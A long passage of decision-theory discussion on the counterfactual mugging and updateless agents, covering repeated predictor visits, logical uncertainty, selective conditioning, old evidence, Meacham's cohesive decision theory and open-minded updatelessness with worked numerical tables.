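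Repetition can matter if a different predictor may appear each time. Suppose the agent opens Caspian's magic box once a day. Omega comes out with probability s and the contrary predictor with probability 1 − s. s is the same every day, but the agent doesn't know it, and its prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Omega tosses a new coin at each visit. At the end of each day, the agent learns which predictor came out and how any coin landed.

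The contrary predictor in this example predicts what the agent, after the visits it has *actually* had, would do if Omega came out today and reported tails. It pays $10,000 if the agent would refuse.

Suppose the first n visitors were all Omegas, and another Omega now asks for money. The answer influences only worlds where the first n visitors were Omegas. If one of them had been a contrary predictor, today's visitor would be concerned with the answer to a different history, so that world cancels. The remaining worlds have these weights:

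Omega comes again: ∫₀¹ s^(n+1) ds = 1/(n + 2)

The contrary predictor comes: ∫₀¹ s^n (1 − s) ds = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2))

The ratio of the second weight to the first is 1/(n + 1). Earlier coin tosses affect both weights equally, so they don't change it.

| Omegas seen before today (n) | Ratio of contrary predictor to Omega | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $2,475.00 | $5,000.00 | Refuse |
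| 1 | 0.5 | $1,650.00 | $1,666.67 | Refuse |
| 2 | 0.333 | $1,237.50 | $833.33 | Pay |
| 3 | 0.25 | $990.00 | $500.00 | Pay |
| 9 | 0.1 | $450.00 | $90.91 | Pay |

The agent refuses the first two Omegas and pays from the third onwards, without revising its prior over s. The values in the table fall as n grows because long runs of Omegas are less probable beforehand, but the agent's choice depends only on the comparison within each row.

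In effect, the agent conditions on the record of earlier visits, but not on today's visitor or today's coin. It doesn't need a special rule for this, because the record is the same in every world that the answer influences, while today's visitor and coin differ between those worlds. A good record can therefore favour Omega even if the agent fixed its prior before the first meeting.

Contrary predictors can build up a record in the same way. After *a* visits from Omega and *b* from contrary predictors, the ratio is (*b* + 1)/(*a* + 1). An agent that has met one contrary predictor must therefore have met at least four Omegas before it pays the next one.

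The result also depends on a prior that connects past visitors with future ones. If the agent is certain from the start that s is one half, a run of Omegas is just luck. The two predictors then have equal weight after every record, and the agent refuses even after a thousand Omegas.

### Histories that never happened

The record helps only if the contrary predictor's rewards depend on the agent's actual past. Suppose instead that on day n + 1 it predicts what the agent would do if all n earlier visitors had been Omegas and Omega came again today. It then rewards the agent for refusing in this imagined case, whatever actually happened on the earlier days.

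Every world where a contrary predictor comes on day n + 1 now depends on the answer, and these worlds have a total weight of one half. The worlds where Omega comes after n earlier Omegas still have a weight of 1/(n + 2). The ratio of the first weight to the second is (n + 2)/2, which is 1 at the first meeting, 2 after two Omegas and 6 after ten. Sightings of Omega weaken the case for paying, because a longer run of Omegas is less probable while the weight of the contrary predictor's worlds stays at one half.

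Even a few predictors of this kind can eventually outweigh the record. Suppose 99 percent of contrary predictors consider the agent's actual past and 1 percent consider the imagined run of Omegas. The ratio is then

0.99/(n + 1) + 0.01 × (n + 2)/2

The agent refuses the first two Omegas, as before, and starts paying at the third. It still pays when it has seen 94 earlier Omegas, but once it has seen 95, the ratio rises above 0.495 and it refuses again. By then, a conditioning agent would be almost certain that the next visitor will be another Omega, while the updateless agent is again mainly concerned with worlds where many of the visitors were something else.

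This example supports a worry, quoted in the discussion of *in defense of open minded udt*, that an updateless agent with a broad prior "will probably not learn" because it will obey imaginary gods. Stronger evidence doesn't help here, just as stronger testimony didn't help against the god who rewards people for disregarding testimony.

The severity of the problem depends on how common such predictors are in the prior. A predictor that considers the agent's real past has to imagine only one change, Omega's arrival today. A predictor that considers an imagined past also needs a specification of that past, which would reduce its weight under the universal prior. But the short rule that rewards never giving money to a stranger doesn't specify any history, so a good record doesn't protect the agent against it.

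### Proofs and logical uncertainty

One participant in the June 2010 discussion wanted Omega to prove that the contrary predictor had negligible prior weight all along. Their reason was that an observation can't make a possible world impossible. To an updateless agent, it can only show which situations the agent's choice controls and settle questions of logic.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something that already follows from what the agent knows, such as a digit of pi it hasn't calculated. An agent can be uncertain about its own prior in this way. The universal prior fixes the weights of Omega and the contrary predictor, but the agent may not know which of them has the shorter program.

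Suppose the agent thinks the ratio of the contrary predictor's weight to Omega's is equally likely to be 0.1 or 2. The average is 1.05, so it would refuse to pay. Omega then presents a valid proof that the ratio is 0.1. At that ratio, paying is worth 4,950 × O and refusing only 1,000 × O. The agent's prior hasn't changed, but the agent has learned from the proof what that prior implies, and this seems to give it a reason to pay.

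Researchers disagree about whether an updateless agent may act on such a proof. Dai's original theory relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate the consequences of each choice, and he left open how to treat logical uncertainty.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* replaces Omega's coin with the millionth digit of pi. An AI that can't calculate the digit has to write a program that can, and Omega will later ask the program for $100 if the digit is even. For the AI, writing a program that pays is like accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI considers odd and even equally likely, the bet is worth $4,950 on average, so it should write a program that pays. Yet the program may later have to pay despite having a proof that the digit is even, which means that the world where it would have won $10,000 was never logically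 possible.

A commenter on the post distinguished two kinds of observation. An agent that opens a box usually learns only where it is among the possible worlds, since the box is full in some and empty in others. An agent that uses a calculator can learn something about all of them, because working calculators give the same answer to the same sum in every world. Learning a logical fact can therefore change the value of a whole policy. The commenter didn't know how an agent should weigh its views before and after learning such a fact, but thought that in this puzzle it should probably refuse to pay.

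Another commenter doubted that the puzzle was well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega has to predict what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even, but a correct verification could never give that result. A third suggested that Omega could compare proofs. If "the digit is even, so the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is even, so the agent refuses", Omega should predict that the agent would pay.

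The same disagreement applies to a proof about the contrary predictor. If the ratio were really 2, there could be no valid proof that it was 0.1, so a contrary predictor would have to predict how the agent would respond to something impossible. If there is no fact about how the agent would respond, paying when it sees a valid proof affects only the case where the ratio is 0.1, and the agent can use the proof without giving up its original standpoint.

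But if the contrary predictor can answer the question, perhaps by comparing proofs, as the third commenter suggested, the agent's choice also matters in the case where the ratio is 2. The same is true if the agent can't reliably tell a valid proof from a false one. A participant in the 2010 discussion imagined Omega tampering with the mind of the agent's counterfactual self to make it believe a false proof.

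Omega could also prove a minimum for its own weight much more easily than a maximum for the contrary predictor's. By presenting a program for itself shorter than any the agent knew of, Omega could show that the universal prior had given it more weight than the agent thought. To prove a limit on the contrary predictor's weight, Omega would have to rule out every short program that might produce such a predictor, and no general method can determine what every program does. The new program might even raise the agent's estimate of the contrary predictor's weight, because a program for the contrary predictor could reuse much of it.

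## Putting the observation into the prior

The usual argument for paying Omega requires the agent to condition on Omega's existence but not on how the coin landed. An agent could build this into its prior by assuming from the start that Omega exists, but it would then need a reason not to assume the coin's result as well.

### Keeping Omega and setting aside the coin

Nesov set aside only the coin because this leaves a problem the agent can solve. But that alone can't justify the answer, because setting aside other facts leaves problems that are just as easy to solve. If the agent in winwonce's example keeps the result of the toss and forgets which predictor it met, the calculation is equally short and favours refusing by $6,700.

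A better defence is that Omega runs its game whichever way the coin lands, so taking the game as given leaves the toss open. But Omega doesn't run the game in the contrary predictor's world. A weaker fact holds in all three worlds, which is that some predictor's payment depends on how the agent would answer Omega. An agent can safely take a fact as given if it holds in every world that the answer influences, so it can use this weaker fact but not the fact that Omega runs its game. Using the weaker fact multiplies the weights of Omega and the contrary predictor by the same amount, so paying is still better only if the contrary predictor's weight is below 0.495 times Omega's. Taking Omega as given is a harmless shortcut if contrary predictors are rare enough, but the agent has to consult its prior to find out whether they are.

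Someone replying to winwonce suggested a broader policy of cooperating with any being the agent has good reason to think exists. On learning of Omega, the agent would act as though it had always been committed to cooperating with Omega. When winwonce asked whether this meant updating, the discussion turned to the red and green buttons. The policy need not involve updating, because an agent can rank "cooperate with whoever turns up" in advance like any other policy. But in the magic box, it earns no more than a policy of paying Omega. The agent would cooperate with No-mega too, but No-mega's reward depends on what the agent would have told Omega, and this agent would have paid.

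### What the shortcut costs

We can use the magic box to measure what selective conditioning costs. No-mega comes out of the box with probability p, and Omega comes out otherwise. An updateless agent that knows p picks the better policy before opening the box. A selective conditioner pays whenever Omega asks, and a fully updating agent refuses. The table shows their average winnings, as judged before the box opens.

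| p | Updateless | Selective conditioning | Full updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $4,702.50 | $4,702.50 | $500 |
| 0.20 | $3,960 | $3,960 | $2,000 |
| 0.50 | $5,000 | $2,475 | $5,000 |
| 0.80 | $8,000 | $990 | $8,000 |

When p is 0.2, selective conditioning does as well as the updateless rule and earns $1,960 more than full updating. When p is 0.5, it earns $2,525 less than either. Selective conditioning cannot beat the updateless rule on this measure, because the updateless agent has already compared paying with its other policies.

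Selective conditioning also recreates a conflict that updatelessness was supposed to remove. Before a box with a p of 0.5 opens, the selective conditioner has observed nothing, so it agrees that refusing is the better plan. Once Omega steps out, it disregards No-mega's world and pays. So before the box opens, it should be willing to spend up to $2,525 on a device that would make it refuse. Critics of ordinary conditioning make the same complaint about a box with a p of 0.2, where a fully updating agent should be willing to spend up to $1,960 on a device that would make it pay.

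Unlike the selective conditioner, an updateless agent needs a value for p, but when p is hard to estimate it can use p's average value. If it thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average is 0.5 and it should refuse.

### Where the one half comes from

A couple of weeks after Nesov's post, another LessWrong writer asked where payers get the probability of one half in their calculation. They get it from Omega, who says that the coin was fair. So a payer relies on that part of Omega's speech but sets aside the part about tails.

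The writer then replaced the coin with an urn containing a red or a blue marble. Omega gives the agent 1,000 units of utility if the marble is red and asks for 1,000 if it is blue. As before, only an agent that would hand over the 1,000 can receive the reward. The agent has spent years investigating the marble's colour, and its estimate has risen and fallen. Other people have been running a prediction market on the colour without the agent's knowledge, and Omega now shows the agent a chart of the prices. Which probability should the agent use?

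If q is the probability of red, a policy of handing over the 1,000 units is worth 1,000 × (2q − 1) units. Here are some possible values of q for an agent that learns the marble is blue.

| Standpoint | q | Value of agreeing to pay |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's first guess | 0.30 | −400 |
| Its estimate after years of investigation | 0.70 | 400 |
| The market price on the previous day | 0.55 | 100 |
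| After Omega reveals the colour | 0 | −1,000 |

An agent that sets aside the colour could return to any of the first three standpoints, and whether it should pay depends on which one it chooses. This problem is easy to miss with a fair coin, because nobody has evidence about how it will land and so the probability is the same from every standpoint before the toss. Predictors are more like the marble, because an agent can gather evidence about them over many years. The weight it gives them therefore depends on which standpoint it returns to.

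One commenter answered that the agent should use its prior to find the best plan across all branches, and use what it learns only to identify which branch it is on and so which part of the plan to carry out. The commenter added that this works if the prior is inside the agent, but less well if the agent has to construct the prior from information in the real branch. Nesov's agent has to construct its prior this way, since it learns of the coin and Omega's terms only when Omega speaks.

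### Counting the same evidence twice

An agent that puts an observation into its prior may later use it again by mistake. Suppose its odds for Omega against the contrary predictor are 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent for Omega. It then finds an old chronicle that would be ten times as likely to exist if Omega were the real one. Multiplying by ten gives odds of 10 to 4, or about 71 percent. If the agent records these odds as its prior and then multiplies by ten again when it reviews the chronicle, it gets 100 to 4, or about 96 percent.

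Counting the chronicle twice can change the agent's decision. If the contrary predictor offers $50,000, paying is the better policy only if that predictor's weight is below 0.099 times Omega's. The ratio is 0.4 when the agent counts the chronicle once, so it should refuse to pay. Counting the chronicle twice lowers the ratio to 0.04, and the agent would wrongly pay.

Ordinary conditioning guards against this. It raises the probability of the evidence to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* notes, so conditioning on the same evidence again has no effect.

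An updateless agent can lose this safeguard if it changes its prior and then ranks policies as usual, because the ranking already accounts for how likely each observation is in each world. The woman who gave rain a 5 percent chance leaves her umbrella at home under a dark sky if she ranks her policies before looking outside. But if she sees the dark sky, raises her prior for rain to 17 percent and then ranks policies for dark skies, she will act as though the chance of rain were 46 percent and take the umbrella, as if she had seen two independent signs of rain.

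She can avoid this by removing every world without a dark sky from her prior, so that the sky has no further effect on the odds. For an agent facing Omega, this solution removes too much. The full observation is that Omega asks for money and reports tails, which is false in both the heads world and the contrary predictor's world. If the agent removes both, only the tails world remains, and the agent refuses to pay. An agent that wants to pay must therefore put only part of the observation into its prior, and it has to justify which part it chose.

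### Old evidence and priors estimated from data

Philosophers of science have a related difficulty with facts that are already known. According to *Postlude on old evidence* (Barnes 2009), Clark Glymour raised it in his 1980 essay "Why I am not a Bayesian" and named it the problem of old evidence. On the Bayesian account, evidence supports a hypothesis if the hypothesis is more probable given the evidence than without it. But if scientists already know the evidence, its probability is 1, and taking it as given makes no hypothesis more probable. Eells notes that this result follows from the usual axioms of probability and seems to imply that known facts cannot support newly invented theories.

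Known facts seem to support new theories. LessWrong's *problem of old evidence* gives the example of a slow shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers already knew about when general relativity explained it better than any existing theory. Garber distinguishes this objection from the usual complaint that Bayesians assume unrealistically precise beliefs. Jefferys replies in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data* that Glymour's argument contains an elementary error.

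A common remedy is to estimate the theory's probability without the known fact, and then add the fact back. Suppose a theory has a probability of 10 percent without the fact, and the fact is 90 percent likely if the theory is true and 10 percent likely if it is false. Adding the fact back raises the theory's probability to 50 percent. But the initial 10 percent must ignore the fact. If scientists already found the theory more plausible because it explained Mercury's orbit, this remedy would count the orbit twice.

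Readers of Nesov's thread faced a similar difficulty, since they heard of Omega before No-mega. To give No-mega a prior weight, they had to imagine not having heard Nesov's story. No-mega may seem far-fetched partly because the story describes Omega, which is a reason to be wary of winwonce's sense that Omega is more likely to exist. The remedy for old evidence also involves imagining not knowing a fact, but the scientist then updates on that fact and the updateless agent does not.

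Statisticians sometimes estimate a prior from their data, using empirical Bayes methods. For example, a statistician with small samples from 50 factories might use the spread of defect rates across all of them as the prior for each one. This pulls an extreme estimate for one factory towards the average. Each sample is counted twice, in the prior and as evidence, but the double counting is small because each factory supplies only about a fiftieth of the prior.

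With only one factory, the prior and the update use the same data. If the statistician builds a prior from ten inspected items, gives it the weight of ten observations and then updates it on the same ten items, each item is counted twice. The standard error will be about 29 percent too small, so the estimate will look more precise than it is.

An agent that has met only one predictor is in the same position as a statistician with one factory. An agent that has met 50 could leave out today's predictor and estimate how common each kind is from the other 49. The updateless agent that opened a magic box every day did something similar, because its best policy depended on earlier visitors but not on the current one. Empirical Bayes therefore gives some support for using a long record, but none for using a single unprecedented sighting.

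### Evidence from before the prior was fixed

A record counts only if it comes before the agent fixes its prior. We can see why from the viewpoint of someone who builds an updateless agent and will receive whatever it earns. The builder has to choose the agent's probabilities now, so it makes sense to use everything they have learned so far.

Here are three builders who know different things. Each assumes that the agent will be dealing with the magic box.

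| What the builder knows | Gain from paying rather than refusing | What the agent will do |
|---|---|---|
| The two predictors are equally likely | −$2,525 | Refuse |
| A record makes the contrary predictor a tenth as likely as Omega | $3,591 | Pay |
| Omega has come out and the coin has landed tails | −$100 | Refuse |

The second builder's way of favouring Omega is legitimate as long as the record accurately shows how common the two predictors are. The agent can then pay without updating on anything it sees itself.

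One LessWrong writer suggests thinking of an agent built like this as a strict follower of duty. It cares only whether its action scores highest on the function its builder installed. The probabilities in that function no longer express its beliefs, so evidence against them gives it no reason to change what it does. This helps explain how an agent could willingly lose $100. But it doesn't make the builder's probabilities any better, and a person deciding whether to pay Omega has no builder to defer to.

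A person can still have an earlier standpoint of their own. In an example from a LessWrong thread, a company sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize. One day, the company offers the last two tickets while you are out, and your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks you for his $100 back. Before that day, you knew how the contest worked but not which ticket would win. From that standpoint, buying one of the last two tickets had an expected profit of $4,900, so you would have wanted Bob to do it.

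Readers objected that repaying Bob is an investment in a friendship, and that his offer did not depend on a prediction of whether you would repay him. These are real differences from the mugging. But the example also shows, by contrast, that Nesov's agent never knew the terms without also knowing the result.

An agent that grows up in a world where Omega is well known can learn about Omega before meeting it. In an earlier puzzle set in Ancient Greece, a traveller meets either a beggar or a god each day, and the god gives a gold coin to travellers who would have given a beggar a penny. Suppose the coin is worth 100 pennies and one encounter in 50 is with a god. Giving to beggars then gains the traveller an average of 1.02 pennies a day. The traveller can learn how common gods are before setting out, and need not change the plan after meeting a beggar. If some gods reward travellers who refuse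 beggars, the traveller also needs to know how common those gods are.

A prior can include the coin's result as legitimately as it can include evidence about Omega. A commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that an agent built for the tails world, with a prior and values that do not extend to heads, has no reason to pay. When a participant in a later discussion asked who would want to build such an agent, the answer was makers who already knew they were in the losing branch and did not want to act updatelessly about it. Such makers are possible, since more rational agents must ultimately come from something less rational. Fixing the prior early therefore allows it to include Omega's record, but excludes the coin's result only if the toss comes later.

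### Acting on a plan the agent never made

Defenders of ordinary conditioning can say that the agent's only problem is that it had no chance to commit before the toss. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) examines a defence of this kind that he finds in work by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. According to what he calls the Binding Principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents that cannot bind themselves to a plan.

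In one of the paper's cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. The first is half the apple, the second a quarter, and so on. Each piece is worth its size to her, but she will lose 10 units if she accepts infinitely many. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off accepting the one on offer, so she accepts them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused every piece. If she could bind herself, she would accept only some finite number.

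Meacham rejects the Binding Principle because an agent that can bind itself has extra options and so faces a different problem. Eve would have done well in that problem, but her rule is still at fault if another would have helped her in this one. He describes such a rule, cohesive decision theory, which ranks whole strategies by the agent's initial probabilities and values, much as the updateless rule does. The agent needs neither an earlier plan nor special willpower, so the theory suits Nesov's agent, which never had a chance to plan.

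The choice then depends on which beliefs count as initial. Meacham considers using the agent's actual first beliefs, but finds it arbitrary to prefer the first to the last. He finds an ur-prior more attractive, which excludes all evidence, including any record of Omega. He credits Dennis Whitcomb with a third option, the initial beliefs of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. If that situation includes a world where Omega is well known, the ideal subject might favour Omega from the start, but the suggestion doesn't specify how much of the situation to include.

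Several people objected to Meacham that an agent should do what seems reasonable given its current beliefs. He replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" means whatever standard decision theory recommends. If it means whatever cohesive decision theory recommends, the agent already does what is reasonable. We should accept the rule to the extent that its recommendations are intuitively correct. That argument is good in Eve's case but weaker in the mugging, where people have conflicting intuitions about paying.

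A footnote in the paper considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent's initial beliefs already include what is in the boxes. This agent never expects to get rich by taking one box, so taking both does not go against any earlier hope. But Meacham says that if the agent also knows the predictions came from a highly reliable chance process, its initial beliefs do not match the chances. By the same reasoning, an agent built to start out certain of tails has a faulty prior if it also knows the coin was fair. This is a good reason to leave the result of the coin toss out of the prior, but not a reason to include Omega.

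### An agent unsure of its own prior

Meacham also describes a version of the rule for agents that do not know what their initial beliefs were. The agent considers each set of beliefs it might have started with and weights it by how likely it now thinks it is that it started with that set. Meacham does not discuss the counterfactual mugging, but his rule could let an agent take Omega's appearance into account without also taking the result of the coin toss into account.

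Suppose the agent's makers knew p in their region and gave the agent an initial belief to match. The agent has forgotten whether this value was 0.2 or 0.5 and thinks the two equally likely. Paying is then worth $3,217.50 on average and refusing is worth $3,500, so the agent plans to refuse.

Omega now comes out of the box and reports tails. Omega had an 80 percent chance of appearing if p is 0.2 and a 50 percent chance if p is 0.5, so the agent becomes about 62 percent confident that its initial value was 0.2. The coin result doesn't affect this confidence, because tails is equally likely in both regions. Paying is now worth about $3,389 and refusing about $3,154, so the agent pays.

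This approach treats the two facts differently for a principled reason, since Omega's appearance is evidence about the agent's initial beliefs and how the coin landed is not. But the agent's policy of paying still earns $282.50 less than a policy of refusing, judged before the box opened, so the agent has the same conflict as a selective conditioner. The agent also has to be unsure of its own prior, because if it could look up the value its makers chose, it would learn nothing new about that value from seeing Omega.

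### How far back to go

One philosopher is sympathetic to acting on the plan one would have committed to, but doubts that anyone knows which standpoint to plan from. We could plan from just before Omega spoke, from childhood, or from some imagined state before birth. It is not clear how much logic an unborn planner should know, or what probability it should give to being born into an impossible world.

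The choice of standpoint matters even over one lifetime. Someone might estimate p at 0.5 in childhood, lower it to 0.2 after hearing about Omega's honest dealings and raise it to 0.4 after reading a sceptical history. They would pay if they planned from the second estimate, but refuse if they planned from either of the others. Choosing the most recent standpoint would use the most evidence but come close to ordinary conditioning.

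The philosopher points out that many people grew up in a religion they now reject and would not want to follow a plan based on those beliefs. If we instead imagine a much wiser version of the child they once were, we have to decide what that child learns, remembers and forgets, and the resulting beliefs may be ones that nobody has ever held.

Even after an agent has chosen a standpoint, it may be hard to tell which plan is best from that standpoint. Most people normally reject an action that they know will only cost them money. An agent that pays Omega gives up this check, so it has less protection against foolish plans. The philosopher does not think this is a decisive objection to paying, but it does make it more important to justify the standpoint by something other than wanting to reach the payer's answer.

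### Whether an agent would adopt the rule itself

An agent that can rewrite itself might choose to become updateless, and its prior would then be whatever it believed at that moment. A participant in Nesov's thread who worked on AI argued that any agent that would refuse to pay Omega would rewrite itself to pay in such situations. The participant spent little time on decision theories that would lead agents to abandon them.

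Another participant developed this argument in a later discussion. An agent deciding now how to act in future situations compares policies by their expected value under its present beliefs, which favours an updateless plan for muggings that have not happened yet. But the new prior also includes what the agent knows at that moment, so it will still refuse any mugging it already knows it has lost.

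The other side accepted this for future muggings but asked what to do about one already under way. The first participant replied that a single case depends on the agent's prior, and that an agent may reasonably refuse a few times while still learning. An agent that becomes updateless after years of watching Omega keep its promises can use that whole record, but one that waits until Omega has reported tails will refuse this time, even if it then commits to paying in future.

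Rewriting doesn't always lead an agent to pay, either. An agent about to open a magic box with a p of 0.5 would rewrite itself to refuse. One commenter imagined an Omega that scans an agent's brain, empties the agent's bank account if it has committed to paying in the counterfactual mugging, and gives it $1 million if it hasn't. Even without the threat to the bank account, this Omega would make committing a mistake if it had only about half a percent of the original Omega's weight.

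The timing of the predictions matters to some agents too. Meacham notes that a causal decision theorist who can bind herself will still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made its prediction before she was born. Nothing she does can cause a different prediction. Similarly, a causal agent that rewrites itself will consider only predictors that have not yet predicted its behaviour. If No-mega has already done so but Omega has not, the agent will rewrite itself to pay Omega, even if No-mega is much more likely to exist.

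Researchers also disagree about whether updateless agents would want their successors to be updateless. One objection is that a decision can be linked to different things depending on when an agent makes it. For example, a person programming a machine today may reason much like other people, while the machine may reason more like other machines when it acts a thousand years later. The person might not want the machine to base its choices on similarities the person does not share.

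A defender replied that this objection fails if the environment responds only to which policy an agent follows, not how the agent arrives at it. The objector agreed that this assumption would probably answer the objection, but thought it too strong to rely on in practice. The assumption does hold for Omega and No-mega as Nesov and Caspian describe them, since both respond only to what the agent would do when Omega asks for the money.

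## Revising a prior that proves bad

If an agent has never thought of Omega before Omega appears, its prior gives Omega no weight. An agent may also decide, on reflection, that it chose its original weights badly. Several writers have asked whether an updateless agent may then change its prior, and whether it can do so without becoming an agent that conditions on what it sees.

### A predictor missing from the prior

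An agent's awareness grows when it conceives of a possibility it had never considered. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, distinguish two responses. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent builds a new prior that includes the possibility, using the weights it now thinks it should have chosen at the start. It then follows the best policy under that prior among those that match what it has already done.

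Their main example is a game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. One driver is a predictor who foresees how the other will respond and moves first. The other driver loses 10 units in a crash and 1 unit if she swerves while the predictor dares. She loses nothing if she dares and the predictor swerves.

A normal predictor swerves if he foresees that the agent would dare no matter what he did, and dares if he foresees that his daring would make her swerve. A crazy predictor always dares.

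| Her policy | Payoff against a normal predictor | Payoff against a crazy predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 |

If c is the prior probability that the predictor is crazy, always daring is worth −10c and swerving in response to a dare is worth −1. Swerving is therefore better when c is above one tenth.

Suppose she has thought only of normal predictors. She plans to dare and expects the predictor to swerve, but he dares, and it occurs to her for the first time that he may be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she dares anyway. If she is open-minded, she works out what probability she should have given to crazy predictors before the game. If she settles on one half, daring is worth −5 and she swerves. If she settles on 5 percent, it is worth −0.5 and she still dares.

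### How this differs from conditioning

A driver who conditions on seeing the predictor dare will swerve whatever her prior was, because she loses 1 unit by swerving and 10 by crashing. The open-minded driver who settles on a 5 percent prior that the predictor is crazy still dares. She can work out that he is crazy and that she is about to crash, since a normal predictor would have foreseen her daring and swerved. She dares anyway because the policy loses only half a unit on average. The predictor's move led her to consider that he might be crazy, but she did not treat it as evidence that he was.

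The same procedure applies to an agent that first thinks of Omega when Omega asks for money. The agent adds Omega to its prior with the weight it should have given Omega beforehand, and leaves the coin's probability of heads at one half. If it thinks of no other new predictor, it pays. If a friend had also mentioned the contrary predictor that morning, the agent adds that predictor too, and whether it pays depends on the weights it gives the two.

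Open-mindedness therefore explains how an agent can add Omega to its prior after seeing it. But the agent can also add the contrary predictor after hearing about it, or merely imagining it. Once the agent is aware of both, it has no reason to give more weight to the one it has met.

One of the proposal's authors later explained that an agent may revise its prior through "philosophy" as well as awareness, where "philosophy" means reflection on the principles for setting a prior. An agent that began with equal weights and came to prefer simpler worlds could therefore start paying Omega, provided that its reasons for the change were unrelated to having met Omega.

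### Choosing what to reveal

The normal predictor can exploit an open-minded driver. If he knows that she would swerve once she thought of crazy predictors, he can dare in order to make her think of them. She then swerves and loses 1 unit, though he would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

Macé and colleagues therefore define a second kind of open-minded agent, which keeps its old policy whenever revising it would let someone exploit the agent in this way. In Chicken, a driver of this kind dares, so she crashes into crazy predictors. If she thinks half of all predictors are crazy, her expected loss is 5 units instead of 1. An agent cannot always be both unexploitable and optimal under its revised prior, and Macé and colleagues prefer optimality.

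One reader objected that this recreates a commitment race, in which agents hurry to bind themselves before others do. Agents would compete to do strange things so that others revised their priors and gave in. The authors replied that a driver who had known about crazy predictors from the start would also have swerved, and normal predictors would have exploited her in the same way. A driver who revises her prior later is worse off than if she had stayed ignorant and faced a normal predictor, but no worse off than if she had known everything in advance.

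That reply is sound if the agent ends up aware of every relevant possibility, but an adversary may reveal only some of them. Suppose an agent aware only of Omega is about to pay, and someone who wants it to refuse tells it about No-mega but not Yes-mega. If the agent gives equal weight to every predictor it knows of, it now refuses, though it would pay if it had heard of both. An agent can partly protect itself by looking for the opposite of every predictor it hears about, though it may not find them all.

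An open-minded agent may also have reasons to become closed-minded. Others might find a fixed policy easier to predict, which would make the agent's commitments more effective, or the agent might fear that further thought would lead it to beliefs it now rejects. But if it closes its mind and then discovers a rule that makes its planned action impossible, its old plan no longer specifies an action it can take.

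### What constrains the new prior

An open-minded agent needs some way to choose its new weights. The economists Karni and Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, which several philosophers have adopted in some form. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, state it for pairs of basic propositions that cannot both be true. If A and B are two such propositions that the agent had already considered, and both had positive probability, then

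P(A)/P(B) = P⁺(A)/P⁺(B)

where P gives the probabilities before awareness grows and P⁺ the probabilities afterwards.

Even if this rule is correct, it doesn't settle what the agent should do in the mugging. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 8 percent to worlds with Omega and 92 percent to worlds with no predictor, and then thinks of the contrary predictor. Both new priors below preserve the ratio of 8 to 92.

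| | Original prior | First new prior | Second new prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega | 8% | 7.84% | 7.2% |
| No predictor | 92% | 90.16% | 82.8% |
| Contrary predictor | Not considered | 2% | 10% |
| Better policy | Pay | Pay | Refuse |

The rule preserves ratios between old possibilities, but the agent's decision depends on the ratio between a new possibility and an old one.

Steele and Stefánsson also argue that the rule is not a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she was working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise birthday party, which had not occurred to you. You now reasonably think an affair is less likely relative to the possibility that they are just warm friends, although you had already considered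 both.

Dividing up old possibilities can have the same effect. Someone who thinks a cinema will show either a thriller or a comedy then realises that the film's language might be easy or difficult. They expect the simple-minded owner to choose easy language, and they associate easy language with thrillers. They therefore raise the probability of a thriller relative to a comedy.

A defender of the rule could say that these people first become aware of something, which doesn't change the ratios, and then learn something else, which does. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing explains the supposed second step.

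*How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* (Pettigrew 2022) adds an example in which your probabilities depend on how many possibilities you count. You know nothing about Jan's politics, so you give equal probability to her being liberal, centrist or conservative. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal. You might reasonably give each of the four positions a probability of one quarter, because you would have done so if you had known about all four from the start. You would then think Jan twice as likely to be liberal as conservative, when before you thought the two equally likely.

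The reasoning is the same as an open-minded agent's, and it can reverse the agent's decision about Omega. Suppose an agent considers Omega three times as likely as the contrary predictor, and so plans to pay. It then realises that an organisation might be using predictors to reward people who resist fraud. It gives this a probability of one half, and thinks that in that case the contrary predictor would be three times as likely as Omega. Averaging the two cases makes the predictors equally likely, so the agent refuses. Under reverse Bayesianism, the agent would have kept the original ratio.

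Some philosophers suggest reserving a share of the prior for possibilities nobody has thought of yet. This is sensible, but an agent that reserves 5 percent for unknown predictors doesn't know whether they reward payers or refusers. When it later thinks of a particular predictor, it still has to decide how much of the 5 percent to assign to it.

Pettigrew examines what six arguments for conditioning on evidence imply about becoming aware of new possibilities. Some imply no constraint, some a modest constraint and some an implausibly strict one. He concludes that reason constrains our response to new awareness considerably less than our response to new evidence. An open-minded agent could use this freedom to give a new possibility whatever weight leads to the answer it already wants. It could guard against this by adopting principles that assign a prior to any set of possibilities, an approach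 Macé and colleagues find attractive, and applying them to each new predictor. For example, if it already gave simpler worlds more weight, it would have to estimate the length of the contrary predictor's description before seeing which policy the result favoured.

### The same coin every week

A prior can also be bad because of possibilities it has included from the start. Abram Demski, a decision theory researcher, discusses this problem in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (August 2024).

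Demski begins with an example in which Omega visits every week and cites the same coin toss. If the coin landed tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it landed heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000 each week, provided the agent would have paid on tails. An updateless agent keeps paying forever, so after 100 weeks on tails it has paid $10,000 and received nothing.

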